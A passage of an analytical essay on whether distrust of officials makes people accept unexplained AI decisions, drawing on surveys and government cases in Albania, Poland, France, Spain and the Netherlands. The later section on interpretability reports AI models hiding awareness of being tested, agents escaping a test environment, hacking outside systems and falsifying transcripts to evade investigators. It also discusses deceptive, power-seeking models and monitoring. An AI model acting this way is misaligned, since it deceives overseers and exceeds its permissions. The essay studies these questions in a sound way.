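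Optimism about technology is another possible explanation. People whose incomes have risen along with new technology may expect good things from AI whatever they think of their officials. The survey found warmer attitudes to AI in emerging economies, and accounting for democracy reduced the difference by 35–40%. Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for how rich each country was, but that doesn't capture how fast its economy has grown.

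The samples may also exaggerate the pattern. Online panels in poorer countries tend to miss people without good internet access, who are probably less enthusiastic about AI. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and their adjustments for education and knowledge of AI should remove some of the bias, but not the part caused by differences that are harder to observe.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who often face opaque decisions get used to them and stop demanding explanations. This is the only idea in these studies about tolerance of opacity, and it is a conjecture, because the survey measured attitudes to AI in general and did not ask people to compare explained and unexplained decisions. The mechanism would also differ from the one distrustful people describe. They say they would accept a black box because it can't be worse than the official, whereas people used to opacity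 might accept one because they no longer expect reasons from anybody.

### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They measured cognitive trust (the belief that a system is competent and reliable) and affective trust (the feeling that it understands and supports its user) in the Chinese DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT. They also asked about trust in the government, especially in its handling of AI.

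The table shows the estimated ratings, from 1 to 5, for people one standard deviation below and above the average in institutional trust.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive trust, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 |

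People who trusted the government clearly favoured DeepSeek, the Chinese model, over ChatGPT, while those who distrusted the government rated the two about equally. Distrust lowered cognitive trust in DeepSeek by 0.45 points and in ChatGPT by only 0.24, and the difference was larger for affective trust (0.48 against 0.14). People seem to judge an AI partly by the state that regulates it, even when a private company makes it.

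Huang and colleagues had argued that the independence and apparent neutrality of foreign models would attract people with low institutional trust. Their own figures give this little support. Users who distrusted the government trusted both models less than trusting users did, although the gap was small for ChatGPT, which the government does not control.

The study is small, and many participants were students of about 19. Some of the questions about institutional trust asked specifically about officials in charge of AI policy, which makes a link with trust in AI less surprising. People in China may also be careful about what they say of officials in a survey. Some participants may give high ratings to everything, which would make distrustful people look warier of both models than they are, but this wouldn't easily explain why the gap is so much larger for DeepSeek. Above all, neither chatbot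 had any authority over its users, and trusting DeepSeek with an essay is different from letting it decide whether you can run a food stall.

Huang and colleagues cite another Chinese study, from 2025, with a similar result: trust in government reduced people's aversion to public-service chatbots. If distrust made people prefer machines, one would expect trust to increase that aversion.

### Whoever runs the machine

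Americans who distrust their government might still accept AI from a private company. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports on a November 2025 poll of 1,501 US adults by the communications firm Proof Strategies. In that poll, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information and 31% trusted information from the government. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* also found that Americans trust AI companies more than the federal government to use AI responsibly.

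But this is a low bar. In the Morning Consult survey, distrust of AI companies exceeded trust by 14 points. A survey of young Americans in August 2026 asked about nine executives, and most respondents distrusted every one of them. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%, while 69% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although they think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies.

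These averages don't show whether the people who distrust the government also distrust the companies. In a survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. At least 26% of adults (67 + 59 − 100) must have doubted both, and at most 59% could have, so between 39% and 88% of those who doubted the government also doubted the companies. The true figure would be near the bottom of that range if distrust of officials drove people towards private AI, and near the top if that distrust extended to companies. The pollsters should be able to find it by cross-tabulating the two questions in their existing data.

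A recent incident shows why distrustful people might worry about who controls a government's AI. On 29 September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led people to speculate that the administration had interfered, but it kept debunking other claims.

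The chatbot's owner had a stake in the election, so anyone who had trusted the chatbot because a machine has no party or stake of its own would have had reason to reconsider. The lack of an explanation presumably made it harder to trust, because users could see that the answers had changed but not whether someone had ordered the change or engineers had fixed an ordinary fault. This is only one case, but it suggests that opacity can make a machine look less impartial when people already suspect its owner.

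Distrust of an institution doesn't always extend to its machines. Sidhu and colleagues describe an American experiment on cameras that catch drivers who run red lights. Black participants supported the cameras more than White participants did when the researchers had drawn attention to the racial make-up of the local police. These participants preferred a machine even though the authorities they had reason to suspect still controlled it. But a red-light camera does a simple job, and a driver can usually tell whether it has made a mistake. A risk score leaves much more room for hidden bias, and most people have no way to check it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, which Sidhu and colleagues also cite, 61% of Black Americans considered it unfair to use algorithms to score people's risk of committing crimes, compared with 49% of White Americans.

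People who distrust officials probably also distrust the AI those officials run, unless the task is so simple that the officials have little chance to cheat. The evidence is indirect, since none of these surveys asked people about the same system under different owners. The Chinese study comes closest, and in it distrustful users marked down the domestic model most. A town that wants to win over people like the woman with the food stall may gain little by announcing that an AI now makes the decisions. She would want to know who can change the program and whether anyone outside the permit office would notice a change.

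## Governments that handed decisions to software or random draws

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a program called Diella the rank of minister and promised that it would clean up public procurement. He presented it to voters as an official with nothing to gain. Poland, France, Spain and the Netherlands have also let software or random draws make decisions or help make them, though with less fanfare.

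Unlike most experiments, these cases involve people who lost something they wanted. They are evidence mainly about whether people prefer machines, and to a lesser extent about whether people tolerate unexplained decisions. They can't show whether withholding explanations makes decisions seem more legitimate, because no government ran the same system with and without explanations.

### Albania's AI minister

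Albanians had plenty of reason to distrust procurement. The country's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, have arrested a former president, the mayor of Tirana and a deputy prime minister, according to Koha. International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025) reports that prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister of manipulating the procurement for a €190 million tunnel.

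Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the Albanian government's website. When Rama presented it as a minister that September, he said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). In the Swiss newspaper NZZ, Anliker recounts Rama's argument that Diella can't practise nepotism because it has no cousins. Like Boyer's oracles, Diella was supposed to have no stake in the answer.

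But Rama also promised Albanians transparency. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes his promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" and every public fund "100% transparent". The government has also said that auditors will be able to check Diella's decisions. Rama was appealing to distrustful voters, and he evidently saw no advantage in advertising a machine that doesn't explain its decisions.

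Diella was also never very independent of the government. The decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also made him responsible for Diella. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which reports to him, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Opposition members of parliament banged on their desks when Rama presented Diella, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

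It is hard to find out what Diella does. Shehu wrote in February 2026 that it was technically still a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Six months later, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella's work on tenders as a plan and said the government had not fully set out how it would oversee them. Koha reports that in December 2025 experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, which is difficult to reconcile with the other accounts unless the experts meant what such a ministry could do.

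The same month, a court imposed measures on eight people, including house arrest for AKSHI's director and deputy director. Prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that systematically rigged the agency's tenders, Tirana Times reports. An investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists, describes alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. On 26 August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times.

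None of this has been proved in court. As of August, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted them. The tender for Diella's development is not among those under suspicion, so the case doesn't show that anyone tampered with the program. But it does weaken Rama's argument, because the officials accused of rigging tenders ran the agency that built and operated the program that was supposed to prevent rigging.

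One of the allegations also shows how little an evaluator that can't be bribed might achieve. Prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A program that can't take bribes wouldn't protect him from such threats, and if they left only one company willing to bid, the program would select that company.

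Critics have mostly asked who controls Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a cover for embezzlement. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Jakes, in the New York Times, reports a worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore corruption. A full explanation of each decision wouldn't satisfy these critics if the people they suspect could also write the explanations.

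The Albanian media scholar Mark Marku told Shehu that allegations against the agency inevitably damage the credibility of the system it manages. That is one scholar's judgement, but it fits the Chinese survey in which distrust of the government lowered trust in the domestic chatbot. Nobody seems to have polled Albanians about Diella both before and after the arrests, so it is not known how many believed the promise to begin with. The arrests did not stop the World Governments Summit in Dubai from giving Diella an award for innovation two months later, in February 2026.

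Anila Bisha, the actor who is the face of Diella, is suing for €1 million over the use of her likeness. She says she agreed to lend her face and voice only to the website's chatbot, and only for a year. The government says her claim has no basis. Bisha told Shehu she had sometimes worried about what her double would say, for example in parliament.

Rama has since described Diella's purpose more modestly, telling the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). But in Paris on 10 November he said that Albania was aiming for procurement done entirely by AI (Aleksi, *"IA do të jetë ndryshim loje", Rama nga Parisi*, 2026).

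A week later, the government presented a new system in which a specialised body makes purchases for ministries. Kalemi's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), the public broadcaster's report on the event, still called Diella a minister, but Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) described Diella's role as helping businesses. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every stage while humans continue to make the decisions.

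Fourteen months after Rama promised incorruptible tenders, people still award Albania's public contracts. His promise shows that he thought distrustful voters would like a machine to decide, but Albania hasn't tested whether a losing company would accept a machine's refusal. Such a refusal would probably need to include reasons, because Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030 and EU procurement law entitles unsuccessful bidders to ask why they lost.

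### Drawing judges by computer in Poland

Until 2018, senior judges in each Polish court decided which of their colleagues would hear a case. The government, led by the Law and Justice party, argued that this let senior judges steer cases to favourites. From January 2018, a computer system assigned judges at random.

Random selection suits the task of assigning judges unusually well. A litigant has little to gain from hearing why she got a particular judge, since any reason other than the judge's specialism would be suspicious, and she will still get a reasoned judgment at the end. Her acceptance of the draw is therefore almost no evidence of whether she would accept an unexplained verdict.

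The justice ministry ran the system. The same government had given the minister new powers to dismiss the heads of courts, and many judges and campaigners distrusted him more than they distrusted the colleagues he wanted to restrain. The ePaństwo Foundation, which campaigns for open government, asked to see the algorithm. The ministry refused, saying it was technical material rather than public information. In April 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published a description of it later that year.

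A description can reveal a bad design, but it can't show that the ministry's computers followed it in a particular case. This matters because honest draws often look crooked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 courts each have ten judges and three politically sensitive cases. The chance that all three cases in a court go to the same judge is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, so this would happen in about three courts even if nobody cheated. People who already distrust the minister will notice those three courts. To reassure them, the ministry would need a draw that outsiders could check.

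In autumn 2025, after Law and Justice had lost power, a new justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, changed the rules for three-judge panels so that the computer draws only one judge and a senior judge picks the other two. Politicians from Law and Justice then accused the new government of wanting to hand-pick judges. Each side seems to have judged the draw largely by whom it would otherwise have to trust, which supports the idea that distrust of particular people makes impersonal procedures more attractive. But politicians and judges had their own power at stake, so their reactions are a poor guide to what ordinary litigants thought.

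### From a lottery to rankings in France

French law long barred universities from selecting students by merit for most ordinary degree courses. When too many people applied, the national admissions system, Admission Post-Bac (APB), gave priority to those who lived in the area and had ranked the course highly. If there were still too many, it drew lots. Bouacida and Foucart had this system in mind when they designed their deliberately baffling algorithm.

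Pupils knew little about how Admission Post-Bac, France's university admissions software, worked. Droits des lycéens, an association of secondary-school pupils, asked for the source code, and the French commission on access to administrative documents backed the request in 2016. The education ministry then sent part of the code on paper, so anyone who wanted to run it would have had to retype it.

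The lottery turned the public against APB. In 2017 it was used to select applicants for popular courses such as sports science and psychology, and in mid-July about 87,000 applicants still had no place. Most of them had other problems besides an unlucky draw, but the idea that chance could decide a young person's future became a scandal. France's highest administrative court annulled the ministry's instructions for the lottery that December. The data protection authority had already objected that an algorithm made decisions without human intervention and that applicants got too little information about it.

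The lottery was impartial, and nobody seriously claimed that anyone had rigged it, but it did not last. Applicants who had worked hard at school wanted that work to count. Impartiality did not make the vaccine lottery popular in Thomas and colleagues' survey either.

The government replaced APB in 2018 with Parcoursup, under which each course ranks its own applicants. The ministry published the central system's code that May. But the decisions that mattered most to applicants had moved to thousands of local committees, many of which used spreadsheets to turn marks into a ranking. An applicant could ask why a course had turned her down, but outsiders couldn't see the formulas. A student union sued for access to one university's method and lost in 2019, when the highest administrative court held that only applicants were entitled to this information.

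In April 2020 France's Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that, after admissions close, each institution publish the criteria it used and say how far it relied on an algorithm. France thus gives rejected applicants an explanation of their own cases and the public a summary, but keeps the local calculations private.

Parcoursup wasn't clearly popular either. Students occupied universities in spring 2018 to protest against what they saw as disguised selection, and about half of applicants had no offer on the first day. Pupils suspected that committees favoured applicants from prestigious schools, and the national auditors found in 2020 that some courses did take the school into account. Parcoursup had replaced a procedure that ignored applicants' merits, but applicants couldn't check how the new one judged them. The protests against both systems suggest that people care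 a great deal about the reasons for a decision, but don't trust every reason they are given.

### A Spanish program that refused the wrong people

Spain's BOSCO program decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. People apply through their supplier, which enters their details, and the program checks those details against official records. The government introduced it to apply the rules on income and family size, not because the public distrusted the officials who had done the job before, so the case provides little evidence about whether people prefer machines.

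The BOSCO case provides more evidence about errors. Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, had made an online tool to help people work out whether they qualified. Applicants who seemed to meet the conditions told Civio that BOSCO had refused them, and Civio concluded that the program was wrongly rejecting some people, including widows. Civio could discover this because the government had published the rules. If BOSCO had been a model that learned its own criteria, nobody could have worked out the right answer independently and compared it with the program's.

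Civio asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and later security, and Spain's transparency council granted Civio technical documents but not the code. Two courts also ruled against Civio. On 11 September 2025, the day Rama presented his virtual minister, the Spanish Supreme Court overturned those rulings and held that Civio was entitled to the code. It reasoned that when the state uses programs to decide on people's rights, citizens must be able to check how they work. It found that neither intellectual property nor a general fear of hackers justified the refusal, and noted that outside scrutiny can make software safer.

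The ruling concerns normative legitimacy. A widow who wants her discount is unlikely to read the code, and a clear letter stating which condition she failed might help her more. But the letter could repeat the program's mistake, for example by telling her that her pension is of the wrong type. Only someone who can compare the program with the law would discover the error. Explanations for individuals therefore can't fully replace expert access to the code, nor can expert access fully replace explanations.

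### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over minor paperwork mistakes, and demanded back their childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory.

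Parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Officials knew little more, since the model's score came with no explanation of what had caused it. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

The software was only partly to blame. Humans decided to demand full repayment for small errors, and the courts allowed it for years. Fully explaining the risk score would not have changed that policy, although it might have revealed sooner that the score used nationality.

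Dutch trust in parliament had been high by European standards, but it fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands. The benefits scandal probably contributed, as did the pandemic and a long political crisis, and nobody can separate their effects. Still, the scandal suggests that trusting publics may tolerate an opaque system for years, and that their trust may be part of why the harm goes unnoticed for so long.

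### What people asked for after they lost

| Country | Who distrusted whom | What the government introduced | What critics wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Public distrusted officials who award tenders | An AI minister, with people still deciding | Control over the operator |
| Poland | Government distrusted senior judges, and many judges distrusted the minister | A random draw run by the ministry | The algorithm |
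| France | No particular official | A lottery, then local rankings | Merit instead of chance, then the local formulas |
| Spain | No particular official | A program that checks eligibility | The source code |
| Netherlands | State distrusted claimants | A risk score for officials | Redress and an account of what happened |

None of these cases shows a distrustful public that kept accepting unexplained machine decisions after some people had lost out. Albania has had no known machine decisions. The French accepted the lottery until it affected a significant number of people, and the Dutch system lost its legitimacy once parents' stories became public. Poland's draw has lasted longest, probably because litigants receive reasons from the judge assigned to them.

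Critics who suspected cheating asked about whoever ran the system, while those who suspected a mistake asked for the code. Applicants and parents needed explanations of particular decisions, but these feature less in the court cases because the organisations that sued were looking for flaws that affected everybody. Campaigners with lawyers and programmers aren't typical of the public, so Civio's seven-year fight doesn't show that most Spaniards care about source code.

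These cases also became well known because something went wrong, and newspapers would write mainly about the failures even if most automated systems worked without complaint. Every year Polish courts assign a great many cases by computer without a lawsuit over the draw, perhaps because people accept it, don't know about it or are resigned to it. Apart from the Dutch figures on general trust, there is hardly any data on what the public thought before and after.

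Albania could still collect evidence on this. Before any software starts to score bids, researchers could ask companies how much they trust the procurement office and how fair they consider its decisions, then ask the losing bidders the same questions a year later. They could compare those answers with the answers of companies that lost under human officials. The results would be more informative if someone outside AKSHI ran the survey.

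## Whether oversight of advanced AI must rest on interpretability

A company that loses a tender in Albania and an engineer who fears that a powerful AI might deceive its makers could both ask why a machine did what it did. The company wants to know what was wrong with its bid, while the engineer wants a far more detailed account of what the model was computing.

People who say that oversight of advanced AI must rest on interpretability are usually thinking of engineers, whose problem is normative legitimacy. Most of the evidence on that problem doesn't concern public opinion. The exception is a set of experiments by Nussberger and colleagues, which provides evidence against a benefit from opacity but doesn't test whether people prefer machines or tolerate opacity.

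### Three purposes of interpretability

Suppose the permit office uses a model that nobody can explain, and researchers find a way to read its internal activity. An expert might discover that the model marks down applicants from one part of town. The office might use the same method to tell the woman with the food stall why it refused her, so that she can contest the refusal. Or the town might try to reassure residents by announcing that experts can now see inside the program, which could work even if the experts had found nothing useful.

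The best-known demand for interpretability as a way to detect danger comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he explains that developers set up a model's training but don't design the mechanisms that grow out of it, so a model could learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Watching the model's behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model would behave well when watched. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

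Amodei would like a test resembling a brain scan that checks a model for faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, before a company releases it. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most such problems reliably by 2027. Amodei expects AI to become so powerful that he finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Even so, he opposed a law requiring these scans because the methods were too immature to know what it should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they test their models.

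Amodei only briefly mentions giving reasons to the people a decision affects, noting that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers this more directly. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person thinks it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must explain to them what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes visas and welfare benefits, but probably not permits for food stalls.

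Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output, and to give them instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. An office could receive all of this and still be unable to explain a decision to a rejected applicant.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did not move the date for Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is debatable how useful the right will be before the end of 2027.

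Neither article requires anyone to trace a model's internal activity. If an office uses a program simple enough to have a rule, it can explain a refusal by stating the rule and the facts it relied on. Interpretability matters for Article 86 mainly when an office has chosen a model too complicated to explain any other way.

### How far the methods reach

When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features" in a medium-sized model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that matches a concept. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so they had found about 3% at most. They could also trace some of the steps in a model's reasoning, through groups of features called circuits. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Texas becomes active and then one for Austin. The researchers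 had traced only a few circuits and expected to find millions.

In another Anthropic test, one team secretly trained a model to misbehave, for instance by exploiting a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability. Interpretability tools can therefore help find such faults, but the test doesn't establish that the teams needed them.

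Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult to reach. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text have done better, and monitors based on them already run on Anthropic's systems, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

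*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. The first copy turns these numbers into a written description, and the second estimates the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the estimates match the original numbers, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

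This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could sound sensible and be wrong, as the woman suspected of the official's remark about the junction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. This should trouble anyone who relies on tests, because the model might behave differently when it thinks it isn't being tested.

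Monitoring currently depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons. This isn't interpretability in the sense used here, because the monitor sees only the text the model produces. Lindsey worries that the chain of thought will become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

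In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. It could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications.

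Nobody appears to have examined the main model's internal activity, and METR could not question the model afterwards. Henry thinks this is a case for interpretability, since editing a transcript does not change the record of what the agent computed. But OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, this simpler method would have been enough in this case.

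Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current lines of research won't produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe, with or without interpretability. Signs of deception are informative, but researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place. He still wants to invest in interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recommended probes, simple detectors that researchers train to recognise one kind of internal activity, as a boring technique that works.

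In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and six colleagues announced that their team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Two of the leading teams have therefore given up, at least for now, on the complete understanding that a strict demand for interpretability would require.

Some invented numbers show what an imperfect layer is worth. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, and that reading a model's outputs catches 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The chance that a model which passes is deceptive falls from 10% to

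(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

A second, equally fallible check could examine the model's internal activity. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the chance for a model that passes both falls from 4.5% to about 1.9%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 4.5%. Interpretability is therefore most useful if it catches models that other methods miss, even when it is no more accurate than they are.

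### From public attitudes to the safety of a machine

Someone who has read the polls about corrupt officials and incorruptible machines might argue as follows:

1. Distrustful people accept unexplained decisions from machines.
2. Oversight of AI exists to make people accept what it decides.
3. Overseers can therefore do without interpretability.

There is little evidence that distrustful publics find unexplained machine decisions more legitimate. People are less opposed to a machine deciding when they have a reason to suspect the human who would otherwise decide. But experiments that varied the explanation mostly found that giving a reason helps, and none of them tested this separately for people who distrust the institution. Participants were also thinking about loans, permits and hospital beds, and accepting a program's decisions there doesn't mean accepting an AI agent that runs a power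 grid for a month.

Oversight exists largely to prevent harm, so it is wrong to treat public acceptance as its purpose, even if distrustful people do accept unexplained decisions. Acceptance is also poor evidence that a system is safe. The Dutch public trusted its institutions for years while tax officials were ruining innocent parents. The problem is worse with advanced AI, because a deceptive system would look much like a safe one until it did damage.

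Suppose again that one system in ten is deceptive. If the public accepts 70% of safe systems and 65% of deceptive ones, learning that the public accepts a system lowers the chance that it is deceptive only from 10% to about 9%. The fallible check of outputs lowered it to 4.5%. Acceptance would be much better evidence if people could see mistakes for themselves, as drivers can with a red-light camera.

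A democratic government can't keep using a system that the public rejects, however safe it is, so overseers need public acceptance, among other things. Even if people accept unexplained decisions, overseers may still need explanations, just as engineers need load calculations for a bridge even though few drivers ask to see them.

If both premises were true, they would show only that authorities don't need interpretability to reassure distrustful people. Experts might still need it to find a deceptive model, and the woman with the food stall would still need a reason for the decision if she wanted to appeal.

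Supporters of interpretability face a similar difficulty if they expect it to win over the public. A tool that only a company's own experts can use is opaque to everyone else. The woman would have to believe the company's account of what its experts saw, and most people have little trust in AI companies. Albania's government likewise promised transparency with Diella, a system it ran itself.

Companies sometimes explain their models' behaviour in ways that suit them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews complaints by the campaigner Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.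 Better interpretability tools would help Anthropic find the true cause of such an incident, but they wouldn't make the company disclose it to Congress.

Research on public attitudes to interpretability gives the argument limited support. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretability across many uses of AI, whether or not the AI made the final decision and however accurate it was. They thought it mattered more when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they favoured accuracy, especially in those same situations.

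This is evidence against a benefit from opacity, since people would rather have an AI they can understand if they give up nothing to get it. They will accept one they can't understand if it makes fewer mistakes. That doesn't count as tolerance of opacity as defined here, because participants compared one AI with another rather than with a human who explains his decisions. The studies also don't show whether distrustful people would choose differently.

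The trade-off is also hard to apply to the dangers that worry Amodei. Researchers can tell participants that a diagnostic program is right 90% of the time because somebody has compared its diagnoses with the patients' actual illnesses. Nobody can give a similar figure for how often an advanced model conceals its aims, so a preference for accuracy is of little use there.

### Do machines owe more reasons than people do?

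Some philosophers also put accuracy first, for reasons that don't depend on polls. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still don't fully understand how lithium works. Many plausible medical theories have also led doctors to harm their patients. London concludes that a well-tested system whose workings nobody understands can be better than a less accurate one that comes with an explanation.

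In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients did die less often in the hospitals' records, because doctors had put them straight into intensive care, so the mistake would have improved the model's score in a test on those records. The researchers noticed it only because that model consisted of readable rules, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network in case it had learned something similar.

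London could fairly answer that the researchers should have tested the network on new patients, in the way a hospital meant to use it, as drug companies have to do in trials. That seems right for medical software but works less well for advanced AI. Unlike a drug, a model that can detect a trial could pass it and then behave differently, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed that it was being tested. London's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary software, such as a program that decides on permits, than for the systems Amodei has in mind.

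In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object that the demand for explanation is unfair because people often expect far more of algorithms than of humans. They think a machine should have to give roughly the kind of explanation a judge gives, which describes what she believed and what she was trying to achieve rather than what happened in her brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their arguments to automated transport.

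Neither side's argument would do much to reassure a distrustful person. The woman already thinks the standard for human officials is too low. If the permit program met that standard, she would get the same sort of explanation that she took for an excuse when an official gave it. A program's wider reach is also a practical reason to ask more of it than of an official. A prejudiced official decides only his own cases, but if fifty towns buy the same program, its faults affect every applicant in all fifty.

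On the other hand, experts can examine a program in ways they can't examine an official. They can run the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's address, and see whether the result changes. This test requires no knowledge of the program's internal activity. The woman would learn more about favouritism from it than from a brain scan or a sincere-sounding letter.

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) offers the best reason to give people explanations, whether or not they are inclined to trust the decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, she argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to institutions with power over them. People can plan around rules they know, and they can point out a mistake if they know how an office applied those rules.

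This right doesn't depend on how the woman feels about the decision. Even if she is content with an unexplained refusal, she has lost the chance to correct it. The right also limits what a permit office may buy. An office that can't find out why its model refuses people can't respect the right, so it should choose a simpler program unless the complicated one is so much better that applicants would reasonably accept the loss.

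Vredenburgh's argument has less force where no particular person is the subject of a decision. If a model inside a laboratory is secretly planning to copy itself to another computer, the people at risk need somebody to notice in time. Unlike a rejected applicant, they have no decision about them that needs explaining.

### Assurance without looking inside

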